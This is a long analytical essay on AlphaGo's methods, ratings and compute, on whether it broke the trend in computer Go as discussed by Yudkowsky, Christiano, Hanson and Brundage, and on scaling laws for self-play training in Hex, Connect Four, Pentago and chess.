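Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo, in 2014. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015. In DeepMind's own tests, it was four or five handicap stones stronger than the best rival programs. That lead equals one to twelve years of earlier progress, depending on which trend line one uses and how one measures the lead. New methods account for a large part of it, but AlphaGo also had far more computing power and a much larger team than earlier Go programs.

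### How AlphaGo works

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier programs and added two neural networks. The policy network suggests moves, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained the networks in three stages, which they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016).

1. **Copying people.** The policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games on KGS. It takes in the board as if it were an image and gives every legal move a probability. In new positions, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. Each prediction takes 3 milliseconds. The team also trained a cruder policy that matches only 24% of human moves but is 1,500 times faster.
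2. **Playing to win.** A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from its wins more likely. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a tree-search program that simulated 100,000 games per move, without looking ahead at all.
3. **Judging positions.** The value network learned to predict the winner of a game from a single position. When it trained on whole human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which brought the error on new positions down to 0.23.

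During a game, the search descends its tree by choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.40 and another 0.02. Before the search has tried either, the first move's bonus u is 20 times as large. After 19 visits to the first move, its bonus has fallen to match the second's, so the search switches to the second move unless the first has better results. The policy network therefore directs the search to a few plausible moves without ruling out the rest.

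The search evaluates each new position it reaches in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and the fast policy plays out one game to the end, with a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaGo averages the two. If v is 0.2 and the simulated game ends in a loss, the position is worth −0.4. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move the search has visited most often.

The network trained only on human games worked better for proposing moves during the search than the stronger copy from the second stage. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider variety of promising moves, whereas the stronger network concentrates on a single best move. They also report that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

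### AlphaGo's ratings

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and five other programs, with up to 5 seconds per move. One version of AlphaGo ran on a single machine and the other was distributed over many. Both used ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as graphics chips (GPUs), which ran the networks.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
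| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 1929 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 1888 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 1298 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | 1148 |
| GnuGo | 1 | – | 431 |

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A score that lopsided is a poor measure of the gap in strength, so AlphaGo also played games in which its opponents received four handicap stones. It still won 77% of the handicap games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

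The handicap games provide a check on the ratings. Under DeepMind's rules, four handicap stones were worth three free moves. AlphaGo's 77% score against Crazy Stone with that handicap corresponds to another 210 rating points, and one stone, or one KGS rank, is roughly 230 points. AlphaGo was therefore about 3.9 stones stronger than Crazy Stone, close to the 4.2 stones implied by the rating gap of 961 points. Against Zen, both methods give 4.4 stones, so a lead of about four stones for the single-machine version is well supported. The distributed version's rating puts it 5.3 stones ahead of Crazy Stone.

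AlphaGo's position relative to human players is less certain. Silver and colleagues fixed their scale by giving Fan Hui his published rating of 2908. AlphaGo won all five formal games against him but lost two of the five faster, informal games. Eight wins in ten games correspond to a 241-point lead, close to the 232-point gap between their ratings, but ten games are a small sample.

DeepMind then built three stronger versions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports their ratings, again at 5 seconds per move. TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks.

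| Version | Rating | Hardware | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | 176 GPUs | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 4 TPUs | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The ratings in the two papers are close enough to combine. The rating of AlphaGo Fan, the distributed version from the first tournament, differs by only 4 points between them, and a chart from DeepMind (2017) also puts Crazy Stone at about 1900. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was rated 3,256 points above the 2015 version of Crazy Stone.

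### How many years ahead

Dividing AlphaGo's lead by an earlier rate of progress gives the number of years the lead would have taken at that rate. The table uses leads over Crazy Stone of 4.2 ranks for the single-machine version and 5.3 ranks for the distributed version.

| Earlier trend | Ranks per year | Single machine | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen's KGS rank, 2009–2013 | 1.0 | 4 years | 5 years |
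| Handicap wins against professionals, 2008–2014 | 0.8 | 5 years | 7 years |
| Best KGS rank, early 2011 to October 2015 | 0.43 | 10 years | 12 years |

The last rate comes from Zen's rank of 4 dan in early 2011 and the 6 dan that Zen and Crazy Stone had both reached before AlphaGo's tournament. Most of that rise probably came before 2013, when Zen was still gaining close to a rank a year. If the trend were fitted only to the slow years after 2013, AlphaGo's lead would equal several decades of progress. When AI Impacts looked for large discontinuities in chess, it counted only jumps of at least ten years. AlphaGo meets that standard only if the trend is based on the slow years.

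All these figures measure AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, but by 2015 the existing programs had fallen behind the older trend. If Zen had kept gaining one rank a year from 4 dan in early 2011, it would have reached about 8.7 dan by October 2015. The distributed AlphaGo's lead puts it at 11.3 dan, 2.6 years ahead of that trend, and the single-machine version was 1.5 years ahead.

Games against people give an even smaller figure. Nick Wedd's assumptions for converting ranks put Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, at amateur 6⅔ dan. AlphaGo was about one rank stronger than him, or roughly 7⅔ dan. Crazy Stone's 2014 win over Yoda with a four-stone handicap put it at 5½ dan. Improving at 0.8 ranks a year, programs would have reached about 6.8 dan by October 2015, so AlphaGo was only about one year ahead.

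These estimates differ so much because the two routes place Fan Hui at different levels. His rating is 979 points above Crazy Stone's, or more than four ranks, but Wedd's assumptions put him only about one rank above the Crazy Stone of 2014. Games between programs may exaggerate the gaps, as they do between versions of Stockfish, or Crazy Stone may have been lucky against Yoda. The available games are not enough to show which explanation is right.

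The later versions are stronger evidence of a jump equal to a decade of progress. AlphaGo Master was rated 2,929 points above Crazy Stone 15 months after the Fan Hui match. At 230 points per rank, that is 12.7 ranks. A trend of one rank a year would have added little more than one rank in that time, so by this measure the jump equaled over eleven years of progress. But no human has a rating near Master's, so nobody can check how many points a rank represents at that level. Master's 60–0 record against professionals shows only that its expected score against them was probably above 95%, and a 95% score corresponds to a lead of roughly 500 points.

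### Computing power

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, with 2 seconds per move.

| CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

AlphaGo's rating rose 987 points from the smallest machine to the largest, which Brundage points out takes the same program from amateur to professional strength. With one GPU, AlphaGo was rated only 252 points above Crazy Stone, which used no GPUs, and Brundage thought the newest version of Zen might have been as strong as this one-GPU version. He found no rival that used more than about 36 CPUs. On these figures, hardware accounts for 959 of the 1,211 points between Crazy Stone and the distributed AlphaGo, or almost four-fifths.

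This probably overstates the effect of hardware. More than half of the 987 points came from adding a second GPU. With only one, 40 search threads had to share it to run both networks, and they had only 2 seconds per move. Crazy Stone's rating comes from the tournament, which allowed 5 seconds per move.

In 5 seconds, one GPU can do as much work as two and a half GPUs in 2 seconds. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was only 152 points below the eight-GPU version, which would itself have gained perhaps 50 points from the extra time. One GPU in the 5-second tournament might therefore have reached a rating of about 2700, almost 800 points above Crazy Stone. Nobody published that test, so the estimate is rough. If it is right, the share of the distributed version's lead that came from more GPUs and CPUs falls to a little over a third.

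Facebook's program darkforest also had plenty of hardware. According to Brundage, its largest version used 8 CPUs and 64 GPUs, eight times as many GPUs as AlphaGo on a single machine. Its best version reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, one rank below Crazy Stone. The KGS version may have run on fewer GPUs, but access to many GPUs was not enough to match AlphaGo. Brundage thought the best test would be a match between the two programs on equal hardware, but darkforest was offline by then.

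Extra hardware during play explains even less of the later progress. AlphaGo Master used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee but was rated 1,119 points higher.

These comparisons leave out the computing power used for training. The three training stages for the 2015 networks took about three weeks, one day and one week, each on 50 GPUs. A single GPU would have needed about four years, not counting the time to generate 30 million self-play games. Although AlphaGo could play on one machine, training it in a reasonable time required more than one.

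### The contribution of each network

DeepMind removed parts of AlphaGo one at a time to see which ones mattered. These tests used the single-machine version with 5 seconds per move.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without simulated games | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Search with the value network only | 1655 |
| Search with simulated games only | 1457 |
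| Policy network without any search | 1517 |

The version of AlphaGo that used only simulated games, an ordinary Monte Carlo program, was rated 472 Elo points below Crazy Stone, so DeepMind's older-style search was not unusually strong. Adding both neural networks raised the rating by 1,433 points.

The policy network contributed more of this gain than the value network. It added 959 points to the version that used only simulated games, and 813 to the version that also had the value network. The value network added 620 points to the version that used only simulated games, and 474 to the version that also had the policy network. The complete program was rated 713 points higher with simulated games than without them, so the value network didn't make them redundant.

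Brundage writes that AlphaGo without tree search beat every existing program that used tree search, but the table contradicts this. The policy network alone was stronger than Pachi but about 400 points weaker than Crazy Stone. He may have been thinking of the version without simulated games, which still used tree search and was stronger than all of AlphaGo's rivals.

Only some of these methods were new. Tree search dated from 2006, and according to notes from the University of Alberta, two earlier networks for predicting expert moves came from DeepMind in December 2014 and Edinburgh in February 2015. DeepMind mainly added the value network and combined it with the search. Even without the value network, AlphaGo was 487 points, or about two stones, above Crazy Stone, so familiar ideas, carried out better and on a larger scale, were enough for a substantial lead.

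These tests also help to explain why Go programs improved so suddenly when chess programs did not. Go programs had lacked the kind of evaluation function that chess engines had long relied on, so they gained a lot at once when good neural networks provided one. A network that evaluated chess positions equally well would have had much less to correct.

The next large gains came from redesigning the networks. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of games and combined each with the same search. Replacing the older layers with a residual network, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Together these gains roughly equal AlphaGo Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee, although Master's training also differed in other ways.

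### Team size and rival programs

Brundage puts the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two working on darkforest. He argues that a fair estimate of how surprising AlphaGo was should account for this effort, the hardware and the large collection of KGS games. Most people would expect a large, expert and well-funded group to progress faster than a hobbyist. DeepMind also had Go specialists, such as David Silver and Aja Huang, who used their knowledge of the game to choose the methods.

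Smaller teams were improving quickly with similar ideas. Darkforest gained two or three ranks in a few months, and its developers said it would have beaten a version of Zen in a KGS tournament if not for a glitch. Zen19X, an experimental Zen that reportedly used neural networks, briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. That is one rank above the Zen in DeepMind's tournament, so the distributed AlphaGo's lead over Zen19X would be only a little over four ranks.

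A four-rank lead is still large, but rivals might have closed it much sooner than the older trend suggests. At darkforest's recent pace, gaining four ranks would have taken a year or two at most. But a few months of rapid improvement is weak evidence for a longer trend, and most of the easy gains from adding a neural network may have come first.

Effort and method aren't fully separate causes, because the large team produced the better method. The component tests measure how much each network contributed to AlphaGo, but they don't show whether two people could have built equally good networks with more time.

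### The dispute over sudden progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could suddenly become far more capable. In January 2016 he described AlphaGo as a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go, and credited this to the paper. But the paper says only that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. A result can arrive ten years before experts expect it and still be close to the trend, if the experts were too pessimistic. Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation was off by only a year or two, which is a reason to think they were too pessimistic.

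Yudkowsky makes a more careful version of the argument in a written discussion with Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had argued that a slightly weaker AI system will come before an extremely powerful one and will already have nearly as large an effect on the world. Yudkowsky replies that a system can share 19 of 20 key ideas with its successor and still be much less than 95% as capable. One of his examples is AlphaGo, which he says broke the trend in Go with very little innovation over earlier AI technology.

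The component tests largely support him on this point. Most of AlphaGo's techniques already existed, and combining them well produced a program four stones ahead of its rivals. The tests don't show that the jump equaled a decade of progress, or that it took few resources. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and thousands of GPU-days available, which was a large new input even if the ideas were mostly old.

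Brundage does not deny that AlphaGo was a major achievement, but he argues that the jump looks smaller after allowing for hardware, data and effort, and that nobody had a rigorous model of the trend to compare it with. He is right that much of the lead depended on unusual resources, but his hardware comparison relies on the one-GPU test with 2 seconds per move, which probably understates the program's strength. He also thought the timing mattered. With the same algorithms, a project 10 or 20 years earlier would probably have lacked the hardware for superhuman play, while one 10 or 20 years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step. On this view, a jump can occur because computing power has built up for years before anyone makes full use of it.

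Yudkowsky strengthened his case after AlphaGo Zero, arguing that Go programs had gone from no real chance against professionals to far beyond them in two years, only because DeepMind improved and simplified the architecture. He had expected such speed mainly from AI systems that improve themselves. He admits he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against such rapid progress. The ratings from 2015 to 2017 do show a very fast rise, and the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master is hard to attribute to more hardware during play.

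According to a reader of that essay, Christiano explains the jump by saying that Go was not a competitive industry. When many companies invest heavily in the same product, they find most of the large improvements early, and each new version is only slightly better than the last. In a neglected field, a well-funded newcomer can make many of those improvements at once. Both games fit this explanation. AlphaGo's main rivals were small teams, whereas many developers competed in chess for decades, and the SSDF list never jumped by more than about four years. But chess engines also had a good evaluation function long before Go programs did, so we can't tell from these two games how much of the difference came from investment.

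The same reader objects to Christiano's argument because companies might compete to build a shallow kind of intelligence that sells well, while a deeper kind earns little until it is nearly complete. The deeper kind could then be as neglected as Go was, and could still jump even if the industry as a whole was competitive. AlphaGo isn't evidence either way, because Go programs had a single goal and everyone measured progress towards it in the same way.

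Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance, thinks Go is so narrow that even a sudden jump inside DeepMind would be little evidence about AI in general. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* summarises his view by contrasting a narrow technology with a city or country, which has to do well at many tasks. A single good idea can transform one task, but it is less likely to improve hundreds of different tasks at once.

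Issawiki asks whether DeepMind itself saw such a jump, and how good its second-best design was. If the team had tried and discarded many intermediate versions, progress would have looked smoother inside the company than to the public. The component tests can't answer these questions, because DeepMind made the weaker versions by removing parts from a finished program.

Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaGo is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. He still counts it against Hanson that one laboratory pulled far ahead of everyone else, and that AlphaGo Zero became stronger after discarding the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge, spread across many contributors, to keep any one project from advancing so quickly. This expectation failed in Go, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so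 a program can generate and score its own practice games without human help.

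## Strength gained by training through self-play

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and no human games, and after 40 days of training it was stronger than any earlier version of AlphaGo. DeepMind applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in 2017. Other researchers later used it on games small enough to let them train hundreds of programs and measure how strength depends on training compute.

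### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives p, a probability for each legal move, and v, an estimate of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The network's parameters start at random values, so at first both outputs are worthless. Silver and colleagues then ran a cycle of four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. In each position it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by p and v.
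2. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. The program draws its move from π.
3. When the game ends, the program stores every position with its π and the final result z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The adjustment in the fourth step reduces

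loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the legal moves. The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10. The search finds a strong reply to A and sends 320 simulations to A, 1,200 to B and 80 to C, so π is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is 1.12, and it would fall to 0.69 if p matched π exactly. If v was 0.1 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.1)², or 1.21. After training on many such positions, the network prefers moves like B before searching, and the next search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

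The cycle makes progress as long as the search finds better moves than the network alone. *Chessformer* (2026) describes how Leela Chess Zero's network plays better with search than without it, and how training transfers some of that extra strength into the network. The search also makes training take a lot of computation, since each position in each game needs hundreds of network evaluations.

DeepMind compared self-play with learning from human games by training an identical network on games people had played on KGS, an online Go server. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-play program overtook it in strength within 24 hours of training.

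### The rating curve of one training run

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match. Its rating rose smoothly, without the collapses that earlier research had suggested were likely. The second run used a network with twice as many layers and produced 29 million games over 40 days.

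AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero both made most of their gains early in training. Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that the rating curves end in long tails with very little gain. The curves flatten partly because they plot ratings against days rather than doublings of training.

Individual training runs level off even with that effect removed. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, plotted ratings in the board game Hex against the logarithm of training compute. Each run followed a rough S-shape, starting at the level of random play, climbing, and levelling off at a height that varied with the network. To keep improving, a project therefore has to move to larger networks as its computing budget grows, and the best ratings at different budgets come from different runs.

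### The network with and without search

AlphaGo Zero's network can also play without search, by choosing the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Its rating is then 3,055, only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan with full search. With 5 seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero's rating is 5,185, so search adds 2,130 points.

The first AlphaGo's policy network was rated 1,517 without search, so the network alone improved by about 1,500 points in two years. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives a smaller improvement because it lists the first AlphaGo at about 2,200 without tree search. That figure is probably for the version without simulated games, which DeepMind rated at 2,177 and which still used search.

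Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network from random play for 2.5 days on eight GPUs. He rated it at several search sizes against Stockfish 13, whose strength he set by limiting the number of nodes it searched.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
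| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Each rating comes from 100 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points either way, so the last two gains could be equal, but the fall from 141 points is too large to be chance. The two largest searches also ran partly in parallel, which reduces playing strength somewhat. Although training improved the network, search still has diminishing returns, as it did in the older chess engines.

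### Why AlphaZero left no jump in the chess record

AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's training loop with a few changes. Its value output v predicted the expected result, to account for draws, and it did not use the symmetries of the Go board. It always generated games with the latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero switched to a newer network only if that network won 55% of the games in a test match. The search and training settings were almost the same for chess, shogi and Go.

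*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, Klein stressed that AlphaZero had needed only four hours to learn chess. During those hours, 5,000 TPUs generated its training games, and a single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate the same number.

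AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of its 100 games against Stockfish, a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a longer match in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, a score of 57% and a lead of 52 points. The top SSDF chess rating had risen by around 50 points a year for two decades, so AlphaZero was one or two years ahead of Stockfish. In Go, AlphaGo running on a single machine led Crazy Stone by 961 points.

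AlphaZero's rating lead over Stockfish understates its superiority because so many of their games were draws. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so increasing its time tenfold to match Stockfish's added less than its 52-point lead at equal time, or fewer than 16 points per doubling. When programs rarely lose, a large advantage in efficiency produces only a small advantage in rating.

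The size of the lead also reflects how good Stockfish already was. DeepMind's program examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, so the neural network had to evaluate positions well enough to offset a thousandfold disadvantage in speed before it could gain any lead. In Go, no rival had a comparable evaluation function.

The programs also did not compete on equal hardware. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and couldn't use TPUs, while AlphaZero ran on four, each roughly as fast as a high-end graphics card. The first match used a 2016 version of Stockfish, but in early 2018 AlphaZero also beat the newest version at the time. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a strong opening book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with White, but not the match.

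Even a larger lead wouldn't have appeared on the rating lists, because DeepMind played its matches privately and the lists never included AlphaZero. AlphaZero's ideas reached the lists through Leela, which volunteers had to train from scratch, and indirectly through the neural evaluation that Stockfish added in 2020. By then the gain had spread over several years and many versions.

### The falling cost of training

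AlphaZero's training method could be made much more efficient. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication for Go, used about 74 GPU-years to reach top strength. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which surpassed ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs of the same type. That is 1.4 GPU-years, or about 50 times less computation. KataGo used some features specific to Go, but no human games.

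KataGo reduced the computation needed for training partly by varying the size of its searches. Its network has two outputs, v, which predicts the game's result, and p, which assigns a probability to each move. Each game gives v only one result to learn from, so v improves fastest when the program plays many quick games. But p needs large searches, because a small search mostly reproduces p's existing predictions. After the first two days of training, KataGo therefore searched 1,000 nodes on a random quarter of its turns and 200 on the rest, and recorded only the turns with large searches. It averaged 400 nodes per turn, so it could play about two and a half times as many games as a program that always searched 1,000.

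KataGo's network also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. If a player loses a game by misjudging one corner, the result alone doesn't identify that corner, but the largest errors in the ownership predictions are there. Other changes, such as starting training with a small network and moving to larger ones, weren't specific to Go.

Better software alone reduced the compute needed for training fiftyfold, which is equivalent to between five and six doublings of training compute. KataGo's training compute still grew, from 513 GPU-days for the first run to more than 15,000 for its latest networks by 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

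As in the historical chess ratings, the effect of more computation is hard to separate from the effect of using it better. The studies of small games avoid this problem by keeping the training method the same and changing only its scale.

### Hex on boards of different sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder by changing only the board size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had the snapshots for each board size play one another, with 1,024 games per pair.

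Hex ratings can also be measured against perfect play, unlike chess ratings. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at a rating of 0 and measure all other ratings relative to it.

For each board size, he took the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. Between random and perfect play, these best ratings follow

rating = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × b − 4,400

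where C is the training compute in arithmetic operations and b is the length of the board's side. On a 9×9 board, 10¹⁵ operations give a rating of −620, which means a score of about 3% against a perfect player. Ten times as many operations give −110 and a score of 35%. The rating reaches 0, and stops there, at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7. Jones fitted the formula to small boards and used it to predict the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as he included more boards in the fit. The historical records of chess and Go could not support a test like this, because programmers had no graded series of easier games to work through.

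Some of Jones's summary figures don't match his fit. He writes that the distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each increase in board size, but the fitted lower limit, 570 − 270b, makes it 270. The fit is more believable because it puts the distance on the 9×9 board at 1,860 points, close to the 2,000 he gives elsewhere.

Jones also says that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, though he treats this resemblance as a possible coincidence. The slope of 510 Elo per tenfold increase in compute implies a slightly higher win rate, about 71%.

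### Trading training for search

Jones also varied the search compute, from 1 to 512 nodes per move. With ten times as much training compute, an agent could reach the same rating on the 9×9 board using about one-fifteenth as much search compute, down to the minimum of one node. If rating rises linearly with the logarithm of each kind of compute, a tenfold increase in search compute raised the rating by about 430 points, slightly less than the 510 points for training compute.

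In a hypothetical example, two agents are equally strong. The first has trained for 10¹⁵ operations and searches 225 nodes per move, and the second has trained for 10¹⁶ and searches 15. Both have the same network, and each node requires 500,000 operations, the figure Jones gives for a network capable of perfect play on this board.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 10 × 10¹⁵ |
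| Search per move | 112.5 million | 7.5 million |

The second agent takes 9 × 10¹⁵ more operations to train but uses 105 million fewer on every move. The savings offset the extra training after about 86 million moves, or roughly two million games at 40 moves each. Extra training therefore takes less total compute than extra search if the program will run for millions of users, but more if it will play only one match.

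Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation in training, so the rate at which one could replace the other surprised him. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so it can search fewer positions with the same amount of computation. Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four agents of different sizes the same amount of computation per move. Ratings rose with network size, but the largest networks fell below the trend because they could examine too few positions. With more computation per move, the trend extended to larger networks.

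AlphaGo Master was stronger than AlphaGo Lee and ran on fewer TPUs, which fits the general pattern of training replacing search. But Master's new network design also contributed to the gain, so the comparison can't confirm Jones's exact rate.

### Power laws in Connect Four and Pentago

In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they need five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros trained agents on both games with networks of different sizes, repeated each training run six times, and compared 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

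They measure strength in odds, as γ = 10^(R/400) for a rating R. For N parameters in the network and training compute C, they found

γ ∝ N^0.88 and γ ∝ C^0.55

The first law applies when agents train until further training stops helping, and the second when each compute budget is used on a network of the best size for it. In Pentago, the exponent was 0.87 for the first law and 0.55 for the second. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies strength by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which gives the stronger agent an expected score of 59% against the weaker one.

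Dividing the exponents gives the best network size for a budget:

best N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.625

A tenfold larger compute budget calls for a network about 4.2 times as large. It is also best to stop training well before the rating levels off, because a larger network would gain more from the remaining compute. By this rule, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small. Neumann and Gros are cautious about that conclusion, since Go and chess are much larger games than the ones they studied and DeepMind used a different type of network. A smaller network also plays faster, which matters in timed games.

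The two groups of researchers disagree about the slope, and the table puts the historical chess series beside them.

| Data | Compute measured | Points per tenfold increase | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | Training | 510 | 1.3 |
| Neumann and Gros, Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 220 | 0.55 |
| Thompson and colleagues, chess from 1957 | Search | 242 | 0.6 |

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats both the self-play and historical results as power laws in playing strength. The close match between the last two rows is probably a coincidence. The chess slope includes gains from better programs, while the Connect Four agents all used the same method, so their slope reflects only training compute.

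Nobody knows why Hex has more than twice the slope of the other two games. The cause may be the games themselves, or that Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. There are few other studies that could settle the question, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) still names only these two groups for AlphaZero. For now, a power law looks like a common feature of self-play training, but its exponent has to be measured for each game.

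### Where the curves bend

The Connect Four ratings rise in a straight line with the logarithm of network size until the agents come within 10 points of a program that plays perfectly, then flatten because no further improvement is possible. In Pentago the line bends near the level of an almost perfect player, and in Hex it bends at both random and perfect play. The cause of these bends is known, but when a chess engine's gains shrink, nobody can check how far it is from perfect play.

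Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, investigated why the line is straight in between. If players choose at random among Connect Four's seven columns, the starting position occurs in every game, each of the 7 positions after one move in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves in a forty-ninth. The position ranked around fiftieth is therefore about a fiftieth as common as the first. This inverse relationship between frequency and rank is called Zipf's law, and it also describes words in a language. In games between trained agents, frequency fell as 1/rank^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0.

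The agents judged the most common positions best, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search. Larger networks extended that accuracy to rarer positions. A theory of language models predicts power laws when networks learn tasks in order of frequency and larger networks can learn more of them. To test the link, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the agents chose their moves. The pattern of position frequencies and the size exponent changed together, but not in the simple proportion the theory predicts. Neumann and Gros also note that accuracy on individual positions doesn't translate directly into Elo points, so the explanation is incomplete.

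In two other games, checkers and Oware (an African game of capturing seeds), ratings instead rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The fall in Oware wasn't caused by agents reaching perfect play, because agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

Both games end with few pieces on the board, so many games finish in the same few positions. Late positions therefore become unusually common, though search solves them easily. The largest Oware networks became more accurate on late positions and less accurate on openings, which matter much more for winning. During training, the largest network first improved on openings and later got worse. Neumann and Gros suspect that the network retained what it had learned about late positions because their results never change, while its knowledge of openings depended on targets that shifted as play improved. Removing late positions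 from the training data didn't fix the problem, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

Chess and Go usually end with many pieces or stones still on the board, and Neumann and Gros don't count them among the games with this structure. Long training runs can still stall in chess. *Chessformer* took its training games from a 2024 run of Leela, after the run's strength had levelled off. The run used a network of about 100 million parameters and searched 600 nodes per move. Networks of different designs produced equally useful games for training a new network, which suggests that the strength of the searching player matters more than the type of network it uses.

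## Where ratings stop measuring improvement

The top rating on the SSDF chess list rose by only 13 points between 2020 and 2023, after two decades of gaining about 50 points a year. Ratings can level off like this because programs have stopped improving, or because their remaining mistakes decide very few games, even though they make fewer each year. Elo ratings use only game results, so telling these two cases apart requires other evidence.

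### How draws shrink a rating gap

Most experts believe chess is a draw with best play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, two engines that almost never make a serious mistake will draw almost every game. Suppose A and B play 100 games and draw 98 of them. Even if A wins the other two, it scores only 51%, and the rating gap is

400 × log₁₀(0.51 / 0.49) = 7 points

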